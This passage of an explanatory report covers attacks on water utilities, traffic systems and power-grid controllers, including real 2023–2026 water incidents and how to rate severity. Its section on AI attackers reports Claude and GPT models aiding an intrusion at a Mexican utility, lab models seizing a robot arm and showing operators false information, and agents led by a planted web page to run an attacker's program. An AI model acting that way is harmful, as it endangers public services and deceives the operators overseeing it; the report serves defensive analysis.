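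Researchers still use BATADAL. *PIA* (November 2026), a paper on detecting faults and attacks, tests its method on the contest's data, in which attacks last from 24 to 110 hours. But several papers have found the data unrealistic. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) notes that they lack the noise of real sensors, which makes attacks easier to detect. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) points out that after one overflow attack, the tank returns to its usual cycle at once, when it should take time to get rid of the excess water. According to *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), BATADAL also lacks real measurements and data on water quality.

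Taormina and colleagues wanted data from real attacks, but utilities had not released enough detail. They expected such data to show much more clearly what detectors can and can't do.

### The largest leak a detector would miss

Some utilities use machine-learning detectors to find leaks from pressure readings. *Adversarial Attacks on Leakage Detectors in Water Distribution Networks* (Stahlhofen, Artelt and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to fool one. An attacker can cause a false alarm, which sends staff to look for a leak that doesn't exist, or create a real leak that the detector misses.

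They studied the second case by searching two simulated networks for the place where the detector would miss the largest leak. The problem is to

maximise α, subject to no alarm for three hours

where α is the area of the hole, and the search covers its location and starting time. The attacker has no fixed budget and can make the hole as large as the detector will tolerate. The detector predicts the pressure at each sensor from the readings at the others, and raises an alarm when the differences between predicted and measured pressures are too large.

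The first network, Hanoi, has 31 junctions, and the second, L-Town, has 782. In both, the detector was weakest near the water sources. A lot of water flows through the pipes there, so a leak changes the pressure less. L-Town also has valves that smooth out the pressure just after each source, which makes leaks even harder to detect.

Stahlhofen and colleagues assumed that utilities know about this weakness and guard these areas, so they excluded the areas and repeated the search. In L-Town, the detector had missed some leaks of 100 square centimetres near the sources. Elsewhere, the largest leak it missed was 80 square centimetres. The true maximum may be higher, because L-Town was too large for a full search and the researchers tried only three starting times.

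A round hole of 80 square centimetres is about 10 centimetres across. At a pressure that can lift water 40 metres, a standard formula gives a flow of roughly 480 cubic metres an hour, so the leak would release nearly as much water in an hour as the tank in the earlier example holds. The real flow would be lower if the leak reduced the pressure around it. A leak of that size would still probably flood a street, and it might show up as extra flow from the source, which this detector doesn't measure. A utility could therefore notice a leak that the detector misses.

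A utility can use the same search to decide where to add a pressure sensor. But the study tested only one kind of detector, and another might have blind spots in other parts of the network.

### Many sprinklers at once

An attacker can also strain a water network without touching the utility's computers. *Piping Botnet* (Nassi, Sror and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who takes over many internet-connected garden sprinkler systems, forming a botnet (a group of hijacked devices under one attacker's command), and turns them all on together. The attacker's aim might be to waste water, run up bills or reduce the flow to other homes on the same pipes.

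They estimated the water used as

W = 2.795 × N × t

where W is in cubic metres, N is the number of sprinklers, t is the time in hours and 2.795 is the average hourly flow of a typical sprinkler. By this formula, 1,355 sprinklers would use 3,787 cubic metres in an hour, slightly more than a standard water tower holds. Emptying a small floodwater reservoir of 400,000 cubic metres in six hours would take 23,866 sprinklers.

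Nassi and colleagues calculated these figures and did not try the attack on a water supply. The number of sprinklers depends on the assumed flow per sprinkler, which ranges from 0.66 to 4.93 cubic metres an hour for the model they used. Emptying the tower in an hour would take about 5,700 sprinklers at the lower rate and about 770 at the higher rate. The formula leaves out the pumps that refill the tower and the size of the pipes. When many sprinklers draw from the same pipe, the pressure falls and each one gets less water. That would slow the emptying of the tower, but it would also achieve the attacker's third aim.

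The financial damage to each household would be fairly small. At $8 per cubic metre, the price Nassi and colleagues give for Portland, Oregon, the water from the tower would cost about $30,000, or $22 per sprinkler. Losing the water itself would matter much more in a town that has no other supply nearby and must wait for a delivery.

A utility could notice the sudden demand, but Nassi and colleagues argue that its only response would be to shut off the water, which would also leave people without any. This seems too pessimistic, since utilities can often close off one district at a time and could ask residents to turn off their sprinklers by hand. More secure sprinklers would prevent the problem earlier. The researchers reported the weaknesses to three manufacturers. All three confirmed them, and one decided to change its product.

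### Operators, manual control and safety devices

BATADAL's attacks run for a set time whether or not anyone detects them. In a real town, an operator might notice that two pumps had been running unusually long, or a resident might report water pouring from a tank. A simulation without these people is useful for comparing detectors, but it can greatly overstate how long an attack would last.

Staff can often run the pumps by hand, but they have to get there first. In the tank example, suppose they notice the fault after two hours and need another four to reach the pumps and restart them. The homes are then without water for an hour, even though the staff noticed the fault well before the tank ran dry.

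Some safety devices work without a computer, so an attacker can't change them over a network. A float valve closes a tank's inlet when the water reaches a certain height, and a relief valve opens when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. But each device protects against only a particular danger. For example, a float valve that stops a tank from overflowing doesn't help fill an empty one.

Software safeguards are more flexible but easier to attack. *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling*, a 2026 workshop paper, pairs a learned pump scheduler with a second agent that follows explicit safety rules. In early tests, this kept the network within its safety limits more often, at about the same cost. But if both agents relied on the same tank sensor, a false reading could mislead them both.

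Simulations can also understate the harm. BATADAL's simulator assumes that customers receive all the water they want whatever the pressure, so it can't show taps running weak or dry. The contest also left out attacks that interfere with firefighting. Most people wouldn't notice an hour of low pressure at night, but a fire crew that needed a hydrant then might not have enough water.

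## Attacks on water utilities from 2023 to 2026

In the known attacks on water utilities from 2023 to 2026, attackers interfered with ordinary industrial controllers, which follow fixed rules, rather than with multi-agent systems that learn. The attacks show how much harm tampering with a town's pumps can cause, but not how an attacker would mislead learning agents. They also involve staff who notice a fault and run the pumps by hand, which the simulated attacks left out.

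### Aliquippa and Muleshoe

In November 2023, the controller for a booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, displayed the message "You have been hacked." The station pumps water to two townships. Staff disconnected the controller and ran the station by hand, according to Hammer's newsletter account, which draws on US government documents. Hammer mentions no loss of water.

The aim seems to have been political. According to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026), the hackers made the machines display anti-Israel messages during the war between Israel and Hamas, and some of the machines' components came from Israel. Aliquippa was one of many targets. US agencies counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make across the country, including at least 34 at water and wastewater systems. They attributed the attacks to CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with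 Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

In a separate count, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence recorded 29 attacks on industrial controls by CyberAv3ngers and seven by pro-Russian hacktivists between 23 November 2023 and 22 April 2024 (*Recent Cyber Attacks on US Infrastructure Underscore Vulnerability of Critical US Systems*, 2024). This count covers attacks rather than controllers, leaves out ransomware and includes targets outside the water sector, such as food producers.

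According to the US Treasury, as cited by Hammer, attackers got into a vendor-operated control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, and a storage tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. The security firm Mandiant links the group responsible, the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, to Russia's Sandworm hacking unit. New Space Economy reports that the attackers changed pump settings and alarm limits at two Texas facilities. The group later released videos of similar intrusions, so it may have wanted publicity more than damage.

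The simulated attack on C-Town also made a tank overflow. An overflow leaves the tank full, so it wastes water without cutting anyone off.

### Minnesota, 26 and 27 July 2026

A coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota over two days. On the Monday morning, an operator in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, found that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. Crews took the plant offline, and the city asked residents to save water while it drew from a tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours, according to NPR. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that Braham's tower holds about two days of water, so the taps would probably have kept running even if the repair had taken all day.

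Plymouth is much larger, with about 80,000 people, according to Bluefield Research's *Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). It had communication problems at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, so staff ran them by hand. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept services running after the attack affected automated controls. Maple Plain declared a local emergency to support its response.

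Minnesota IT Services, the state's technology agency, counted a water system among the 30 affected if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not service stopped, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). The agency was still working out how many systems had a disruption. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* later reported that all of them "lost control of equipment", a stronger claim than the state had made at the time.

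### Georgia and the national count

The attack with the worst reported effect was in Clayton County, Georgia, near Atlanta. A pump station failed at about 1 a.m. on 27 July, and some customers had low pressure or no water until about 4 a.m., according to WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*. CBS News' *Clayton County issues boil water advisory after overnight pump station failure* lists four communities where customers lost pressure, but not the number of people affected.

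The utility told customers in the area to boil their water or use bottled water, since untreated groundwater can seep into pipes when the pressure drops. It lifted this advice on 28 July after testing, so three hours of low pressure affected cooking and drinking for a day or more. The utility later confirmed that attackers had hit its controllers, according to WSB-TV's *Attacks on water supply* (2026). In Columbus, also in Georgia, attackers got in but service continued.

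On 30 July, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Since 27 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, some of which degraded water operations. The effects included pressure loss and flooding, but the agencies did not say how long these lasted or how many people they affected. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) added that the attackers had locked operators out of their equipment, leading to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations".

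Later counts were larger. The Record reported attacks in at least 12 states. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a map of publicly reported attacks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. In late August, CISA gave its own figure, which Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes. These numbers measure different things:

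| Who counted | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota IT Services | More than 30 | Water systems in Minnesota with confirmed malicious activity |
| FBI and EPA | At least 7 | States where utilities had reported incidents to the FBI since 27 July |
| The Record | At least 12 | States where utilities had reported attacks |
| CSIS | 55 | Publicly reported attacks, 36 of them in Minnesota |
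| CISA | More than 100 | Internet-exposed systems that attackers targeted in July |

Some news reports confused counts of states, systems and utilities. Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* reported utilities in seven states as seven utilities. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reported CISA's 100 systems as 100 utilities, though one utility may own several systems. CISA counted systems that attackers targeted, which may not have failed.

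CSIS rated the severity of the attack on the Georgia pump station as medium and every other attack on its map as low or medium-low. Officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.

### Running the pumps by hand

According to the FBI and EPA, the harm depended partly on whether a controller ran equipment or only monitored it. An attacker who locks staff out of a device that reports a tank's level leaves them without a reading, but the pumps keep working. The same attack on a device that runs a pump may stop the water supply.

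The harm also depended on whether staff could switch to manual operation. American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* describes utilities shutting down the control computers and sending people out to work the equipment directly. Someone standing at a pump can often start it without the controller, so changing the controller's settings no longer lets the attacker control the pump. The EPA had already warned in March 2026 that earlier attacks by Iranian-affiliated hackers had forced some water systems back to manual operation.

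But running equipment by hand takes people, and many utilities have cut staff because they can control equipment remotely. Hammer writes that remote connections let two people run a plant that used to need six. If one worker needed half an hour to reach and check each of Plymouth's 14 sewage pumping stations, a single round would take seven hours. A utility might manage that for a few days, but it would be very hard to keep up for weeks.

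Braham had enough stored water to last until staff took over the pump. In Clayton County, pressure fell, and the water still needed testing after crews restored pressure.

*The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a CSIS commentary by Nikita Shah, says manual control and backup water prevented severe effects "such as flooding or contamination". That fits the known Minnesota cases but not all the others, since utilities reported flooding to the FBI.

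The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation regularly and to test backups and standby equipment. On 28 July, CISA and agencies from Australia, Britain and Canada published advice on isolating essential equipment from other networks, so that a utility can keep supplying water during a breach. Some operators have avoided the problem by never connecting their equipment. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had deliberately kept connected equipment out of his wastewater system because securing it would take too much money, time and expertise.

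### The evidence against Iran

The FBI, EPA and CISA did not name an attacker in their 30 July notices. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) cites several officials as saying that US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attack. An anonymous expert told NPR that intelligence linked the attacks to the Revolutionary Guard, but this intelligence is not public.

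The public evidence is mostly that the attacks resemble earlier ones. A Minnesota intelligence-sharing centre found that they matched a campaign CISA had described in April as the work of Iran-affiliated hackers, according to a memo that Wired saw and Engadget reported on. The security firm Tenable also cited the timing of the attacks, which came four days after US agencies updated their warning about that campaign. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that Tenable suspects CyberAv3ngers because the group has repeatedly targeted small water utilities.

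Resemblance alone is fairly weak evidence that the same group was responsible. The weaknesses were common and the warnings were public, so another group could have found the same targets or copied the same methods. Turan (2026) reports in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* that investigators were considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity.

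Accounts also conflict on whether anyone claimed responsibility. NPR reported on 12 August that neither the Iranian government nor the well-known Iranian hacktivist groups had done so. Shah writes that CyberAv3ngers claimed responsibility and said it wanted to warn the United States to back down. Shah adds that Iranian groups sometimes exaggerate what they have done, so even a genuine claim might not show who was responsible.

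If Iran was responsible, it may have aimed to frighten people rather than to leave them without water. Shah argues that the attackers looked for poorly defended targets and relied on news coverage to magnify the effect. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told NPR that Iran was showing it could cut off water to military sites and data centres, and undermine trust in the government. According to Small Wars Journal, the attacks may have been of low severity either because Iran held back as a warning or because it did about as much as it could.

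Small Wars Journal also suggests that the attackers concentrated on Minnesota because of its role in the year's elections. The FBI and EPA found that contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which could let an attacker repeat one success at many utilities. If a few contractors serve much of Minnesota, this might be a simpler explanation for the concentration, with no political motive. The agencies did not offer this explanation themselves.

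### AI on the attacker's side

Attackers have also begun to use language models as tools. This differs from taking over a team of language-model agents with planted text, because the models work for the attacker from the start. So far, the evidence covers attempts, preparations and a laboratory test, while the attacks that caused physical harm have no public link to AI:

| Case | How far the attackers or testers got | Physical harm |
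|---|---|---|
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, 2025–2026 | Into office systems, but not control systems | None found |
| Activity behind a US warning, August 2026 | Reconnaissance and preparation | None reported |
| Laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, October 2026 | All eight objectives met on a mock factory | None; the equipment was isolated |
| Attacks on US water utilities, July 2026 | Locked operators out of controllers | Pressure loss and flooding |

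The industrial security firm Dragos reported the Monterrey case after investigating intrusions at several Mexican government organisations with another firm, Gambit Security. An unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to explore networks, steal credentials and write tools, including a 17,000-line program. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude identified one system on its own as a possible route to the utility's water equipment, and looked for a way in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any control system.

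Dragos found no new attack techniques, but the models made existing methods much faster to use and let the attacker write and improve tools almost in real time. The case is good evidence that AI can speed up an intrusion into a utility's office network, but not that it can get an attacker from there to the systems that control the pumps.

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, warned that attackers were using AI to write programs that attack industrial controllers. Water, energy and manufacturing were among the most heavily targeted sectors. According to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers*, the agencies judged that the attackers were studying their targets and building the ability to disrupt them later. The agencies called this "an active threat" but named no group or country. They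 wrote that AI dramatically reduces the skill and time such attacks require.

Booz Allen's test went further, though it took place in a laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The company built a mock factory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robot arm, and cut it off from outside networks. It gave the AI models the network's boundaries but no engineering documents or guidance on industrial equipment. The models met all eight attack objectives, and in the last test they took control of the arm and moved it. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that in one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to move from the edge of the network into the control zone and act there.

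The models also recovered from mistakes. One changed the wrong version of an operator's display, detected that the change had no effect, and found the right version. It also identified that it could send commands to controllers while showing operators false information.

The models met all eight objectives, but not every attempt succeeded. A local setting blocked a motor from starting in one run, for example, and a controller at first rejected a command to stop. Firewalls and monitoring tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another way. They relied mostly on the equipment's ordinary functions and on default passwords, so a better-secured factory might have been harder to attack.

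The test also involved no water, and the models had to pause for human approval before anything physical happened, so the 16 minutes cover only the break-in and not the time needed to harm a town. A faster intrusion leaves defenders less time to stop it, but it does not drain a tank any faster. A city like Braham, with two days of water in its tower, would have nearly as long to restart its pumps after a 16-minute intrusion as after a week-long one.

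### Whether small utilities can defend themselves

The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, many of them small. Chris Hughes, one of two operators in Cavendish, Vermont, told NPR, "It's scary that I'm the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Braham's mayor, Nate George, similarly complained that local governments have to defend themselves against foreign adversaries.

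Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told SC Media that expecting a small utility to withstand automated AI attacks alone "simply isn't a fair fight". He wants the federal government to help local staff contain breaches and keep services running, since they cannot prevent every intrusion. John Watters of iCounter, another security company, said in the same article that a typical utility has one person looking after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. He called for direct funding, shared detection tools and regional cooperation. Both companies could gain from such spending.

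But researchers outside the industry see some of the same problems. Bonnie Keeler, who directs the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, cites long-standing underfunding. The centre's article, *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, also mentions an ageing workforce and competition for computer specialists.

EPA is more optimistic. In April 2026, it argued that even utilities with few resources can greatly improve their defences, often by changing procedures rather than buying expensive equipment. It offers them free assessments and training. Bluefield Research likewise attributes the gap between utilities to execution rather than size. The Minnesota victims ranged from the small city of Braham to the much larger Plymouth, and CISA also found attackers targeting utilities of all sizes.

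The known attacks partly support the optimists, because attackers mostly exploited weak or unchanged passwords and equipment that utilities had left reachable from the internet. These problems are cheap to fix but widespread. In May 2024, EPA reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic security requirements, according to Hammer.

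CISA warned that even well-run utilities could miss some of the connections, because operators or contractors may have installed them without documenting them. In mid-November, almost four months after the July attacks, the security firm Securin still found 791 controllers of one type exposed online, according to TechRadar. Some may belong to other industries, but their continued exposure suggests that some owners have not seen the published warnings or cannot act on them.

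The disagreement is partly about who should do the work. The American Water Works Association, an industry group, wants national minimum requirements and federal support, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the water industry has resisted regulation in the past. After the July attacks, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported growing support for stricter oversight and more money for utilities.

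Volunteers and the industry have started to provide some of this help. In August 2026, the National Rural Water Association and the hacker group DEF CON Franklin launched the Water Watch Center, which pays security firms to monitor and advise rural utilities. By late November, it was helping utilities in 26 states at no charge (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*).

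## How the application sets the severity

The attacks in all seven cases work in much the same way. The attacker falsifies what an agent senses, what it learns from or what others tell it, or seizes its controls, and the agent then does something its owner doesn't want. The harm ranges from a lost computer game to homes without water. The table takes one result from each case:

| Case | Attacker's objective | What the attacker corrupted | Measured effect | Who bears it | How long it lasts | What stops it |
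|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft team | Make the team lose | One unit's observations | Games won fell from 98.9% to 0% | Nobody outside the game | Until the game ends | Starting a new game |
| Group that learns by averaging | Make everyone learn one member's goal | The estimates that one member shares | Only the hostile member reached its target cell | The other members, and whoever deploys them | Until someone retrains them | Discarding extreme values during training |
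| Team of language models | Run the attacker's program | A web page that the team reads | The team ran the program in 62% of trials | The computer's owner, and anyone whose data is on it | Indefinitely, if the attacker copies data | Narrow permissions, or a person who approves each action |
| Traffic signal in Cologne | Delay others, or get through first | Queue reports from one road | The average wait rose from 5.3 to 27.2 seconds | Drivers on the other three roads | Until the false reports stop and the queues clear | Sensors that the attacker doesn't control |
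| Navigation in Sioux Falls | Slow the whole city | The travel times that drivers see | Total travel time rose by 50% | Drivers across the city | Until the false times stop and the jams clear | Detecting the false times and ignoring them |
| C-Town's water tank | Make the tank overflow | A reading of the tank's level | Two pumps ran for 60 hours | The utility, and anyone near the tank | 60 hours | An operator who notices, or a float valve |
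| Pump station in Clayton County | Not known | The utility's controllers | Low pressure or no water | Customers in four communities | Three hours, then a day or more of boiling water | Crews who restored the pressure, then water tests |

The cases can't be ranked by their measured effects, because the effects are in different units and only the last row describes an attack on a real service. The last three columns are easier to compare, and they depend mainly on what the agents control and much less on how the attacker got in.

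### What makes an attack grave

An attack can do direct physical harm only if the agents control something physical. The StarCraft attack made the team lose every game but hurt nobody. The attack that made a simulated robot flip over could injure someone if it worked on a real robot with people nearby.

On a road, the harm depends heavily on speed. In *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues simulated a hacked car that brakes suddenly in front of six others. All seven crash, and the study puts the chance of death at 66% and 48% in the two worst-hit cars. Those figures look too high because they assume that each car's speed changes by 92 km/h. The study's own formula divides the closing speed between the two cars, so if they are equally heavy, each changes speed by 46 km/h. On the study's injury curves, the chances of death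 would then be about 0.3% and 1%.

The severity of an attack depends more on how many people rely on the agents than on how many agents there are. A false queue at a junction in Cologne delays the drivers who use that junction, while false travel times reach every driver who uses the app.

The time people have to respond depends on how fast the process moves and what they have in reserve. A driver has a second or so to react to the car in front, too little time for any operator to step in. A water tank can give a utility hours or days. In the July 2026 attacks, Braham and Clayton County both restored pumping within about three hours. Braham could draw on its tower in the meantime, while some customers in Clayton County lost pressure or had no water. Storage is the obvious explanation for the different outcomes, though the two systems differ in other ways.

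Spare capacity on a road works like water in a tank. In another of their simulations, Jayaratne and colleagues disabled one, two or three cars, each in its own lane, on a four-lane stretch of the M25 near London. Traffic was at its normal afternoon peak of about 7,200 vehicles an hour. They measured the effect over the three kilometres behind the blockage for one hour:

| Lanes blocked | Average speed, compared with normal | Vehicles getting through, compared with normal |
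|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 100% |
| Two | 67% | 94% |
| Three | 44% | 59% |

Disabling the first car made almost no difference because the other three lanes could carry the traffic. Disabling the third car did far more damage, although the attack on each car was the same.

Some harm outlasts the attack. A traffic queue clears when the attack ends, but a utility can't undo an injury and a company can't recall letters that an attacker has copied. Harm may also continue after service returns, as in Clayton County, where customers still had to boil their water.

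A small intrusion can become a large one when its effects spread between agents. The hostile member of the averaging group changed what every other member learned, and a planted web page can affect language-model agents that never open it. No one has reported that the July attack spread from one water utility controller to another.

A fallback limits the harm if it doesn't rely on the same agents. In Braham, for example, workers could run the pump by hand. Waymo's remote staff were a weaker fallback in the San Francisco blackout because too many cars needed them at once. A fallback can also perform worse than the system under attack, as in Cologne, where the attacked learning signal still worked better than the fixed timetable that could have replaced it.

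The effect of one factor can depend on another. If a tank lasts until the pumps are running again, nobody loses water, so the number of homes it serves, whether 100 or 20,000, matters a lot only when the tank runs dry first.

### Power-grid controllers that won competitions

The factors come from the seven cases they explain, so a case not used to choose them is a fairer test. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, attacked learned controllers for simulated power grids. Two of the controllers had won 2020 contests in the Learning to Run a Power Network series.

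Every five minutes, the controller sees how much power each line carries. If a line carries too much, it can overheat, so the controller reroutes power by changing how lines connect at substations, or adjusts what the generators produce. At each step it earns

r = C − c

where c is the running cost, made up of the energy lost in the lines and the cost of adjusting generators, and C is the cost of a blackout. In a blackout the reward is zero.

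The attacker learns by trial and error to lower this reward by disconnecting power lines. It can cut one line at most every 50 steps, or about four hours, and can reach only about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss would black out the grid at once. They measured how many steps passed before a blackout, up to a maximum of 864, which is three days:

| Controller | No attack | Random cuts | Learned attack |
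|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, small grid | 813 | 343 | 160 |
| KAIST, larger grid | 738 | 55 | 35 |
| PARL, larger grid | 864 | 104 | 7 |

The PARL controller lasted all three days without an attack, but only about 35 minutes under the learned attack. In most runs against the controllers, a single cut caused the blackout. Real operators normally plan for the loss of any one line, so these controllers were probably saving money by keeping too little in reserve. Random cuts also did a lot of damage, which suggests that a storm could have exposed the same weakness.

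An attacker didn't need a controller's own software to cause a blackout sooner. Pan and colleagues trained an attacker against the KAIST controller, then used it on a different controller from Nanyang, where it cut the average time before a blackout from 451 steps to 98. Against the KAIST controller itself, it cut the time from 790 steps to 18. A contest without an attacker would therefore have picked the KAIST controller, which lasted longer in normal operation but failed sooner under attack.

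Most of the factors point towards grave harm. A blackout is physical, many people depend on the grid, and a grid has little stored power to draw on. The overload also spreads quickly. In one example, losing a line led to trouble across the grid within six steps, or half an hour. That might give a human operator enough time to act, but the simulation doesn't include one. It also ends at the blackout, so it can't show how many homes lose power or for how long.

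The case also shows that "spread between agents" is too narrow. There was one controller to attack, and the failure spread through the power lines. Traffic queues spread through streets in the same way, without agents exchanging messages.

Training the KAIST controller under attack helped. It then completed all three days without a blackout when nobody attacked it, and under the learned attack it lasted an average of 333 steps (about 28 hours), up from 46 (about 4 hours). This is far from safe, but it would give people much longer to take over. Training against random cuts instead didn't protect the controller from the learned attack, and it lasted only 24 steps.

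Pan and colleagues attacked controllers from 2020, so their results are dated, but the weakness has persisted in later controllers. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, found that learned controllers still performed poorly under attack. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) falsified the readings a controller received, without changing the simulated grid itself. Random errors usually had little effect on how long the controller lasted, but a learned attacker cut its survival time and total reward to less than 30% of normal. However, that attacker could replace readings with zero or a very large number, which a simple check might catch.

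Tjhay and colleagues would instead use such a controller to recommend actions to a human dispatcher, who could accept them, ask for an explanation or look for an alternative. Pan and colleagues' simulation lacks this kind of fallback. Tjhay and colleagues did not include a dispatcher in their test either, so it is unclear how much bad advice a person would catch.

More recently, *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) trained a controller that plans several moves ahead. On a small grid, it survived 98.43% of the test period on average, compared with 10.5% for a controller that did nothing. The test measured how well it copes with congestion, so it doesn't show whether the controller would withstand Pan and colleagues' attacker. Researchers are still developing defences for related tasks. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), for example,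 trains a voltage controller under attack.

Most of these grid controllers are single agents. Researchers have tried dividing the grid among several agents, but according to the 2025 survey, each agent still observes the whole grid and has trouble gathering enough experience. We can therefore learn little from the grid results about how an attack would spread among several controllers.

### Why the success rate misleads

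An attack's success rate leaves out all of these factors. Suppose that one attack on a traffic signal works 90% of the time and delays 1,000 drivers by a minute each. Another attack, on a water utility, works only 2% of the time but leaves 20,000 homes without water for eight hours. The expected harm of each attempt is

E = p × n × t

where p is the success rate, n the number of people or homes, and t the time that each one loses:

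| Attack | Success rate | Who loses time | Time lost by each | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signal | 90% | 1,000 drivers | One minute | 15 person-hours |
| Water utility | 2% | 20,000 homes | Eight hours | 3,200 household-hours |

The traffic attack works 45 times as often, but the water attack looks much worse. Comparing them requires a value judgement, because an hour's delay in a car and an hour without water at home are different kinds of harm. The two attacks would be equally bad only if an hour without water mattered as little to a household as 17 seconds of delay does to a driver, which few people would accept. If the numbers were closer, reasonable people could rank the attacks either way.

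Reserves reduce the expected harm without changing the attack's success rate. If the town's tanks held five hours of water, each home would go without for three hours instead of eight, and the expected harm would fall to 1,200 household-hours. With more than eight hours of water in the tanks, it would fall to zero.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the harm is spread across attempts. The water attack does nothing in 98 attempts out of 100, but in the other two the town loses 160,000 household-hours of water at once. Harm may also grow faster than the length of the outage, since a hospital that can cope with one hour without water might have to move its patients after eight.

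To use a laboratory success rate in this formula, an assessor would also have to multiply it by the chance that the attacker gains access.

### How existing schemes rate harm

Security specialists describe harm in several ways, each of which captures some of the factors. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. Its version for industrial control systems has twelve categories of impact. Six cover the temporary denial, lasting loss or manipulation of operators' ability to see or control the system. The other six are loss of availability, loss of protection, loss of safety, damage to property, loss of productivity and revenue, and theft of operational information.

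Denial and loss differ in how reversible they are. The operators' screens recover from a denial of view when the interference stops, but after a loss of view somebody has to go to the equipment and restart it or run it by hand. The attack on C-Town's tank was a manipulation of view, because false readings hid the rising water.

MITRE's categories don't measure the scale of a harm. A pump failure is a loss of availability whether the pump serves ten homes or a city.

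ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO, 2021), a vehicle cybersecurity standard, has a scale for rating harm. The standard isn't legally mandatory, but manufacturers use it to show that they meet UN rules for approving vehicles. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), assessors rate the harm to road users separately for safety, finance, operation and privacy, on four levels from negligible to severe. They also rate how feasible the attack is, then combine harm and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.

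*Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) applies the four categories to two attacks:

| Attack | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating the brakes or acceleration | Severe | Major | Moderate | Negligible |
| Exposing the driver's location and personal data | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Severe |

Rating each category separately avoids having to compare a loss of privacy with a broken leg, but combining the ratings into a single number requires that comparison. The paper takes the highest risk in any category as the overall risk, so if both attacks were equally feasible, they would get the same overall rating. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) also uses the highest rating when it applies the four categories to energy storage. It shows that the categories can work outside vehicles,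 though it doesn't rate feasibility.

Schemes for AI agents are newer. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released a list of the top ten risks for agent applications in December 2025. A companion scheme called AIVSS, at version 0.8 in March 2026, gives each weakness a score from 0 to 10. It starts from CVSS, a widely used score for software weaknesses, and adds to it according to what the agent can do:

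score = [B + (10 − B) × (F/10) × T] × M

Here B is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the scores for ten traits of the agent, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The traits include acting without human approval, powerful tools, long-term memory and interaction with other agents. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if only a working demonstration exists and 0.5 otherwise. M is 1 with weak safeguards and 0.67 with strong ones.

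In one of OWASP's examples, false data leads an agent at a water treatment plant to shut off a city's water. With B = 6.9, F = 7.5, T = 0.97 and M = 1, the score is 9.2. Another example, in which an attacker uses a deepfake to extort money from a chief executive, scores 9.3. OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equivalent. Both scores are in the "critical" band, so the shutoff and the extortion would get the same priority.

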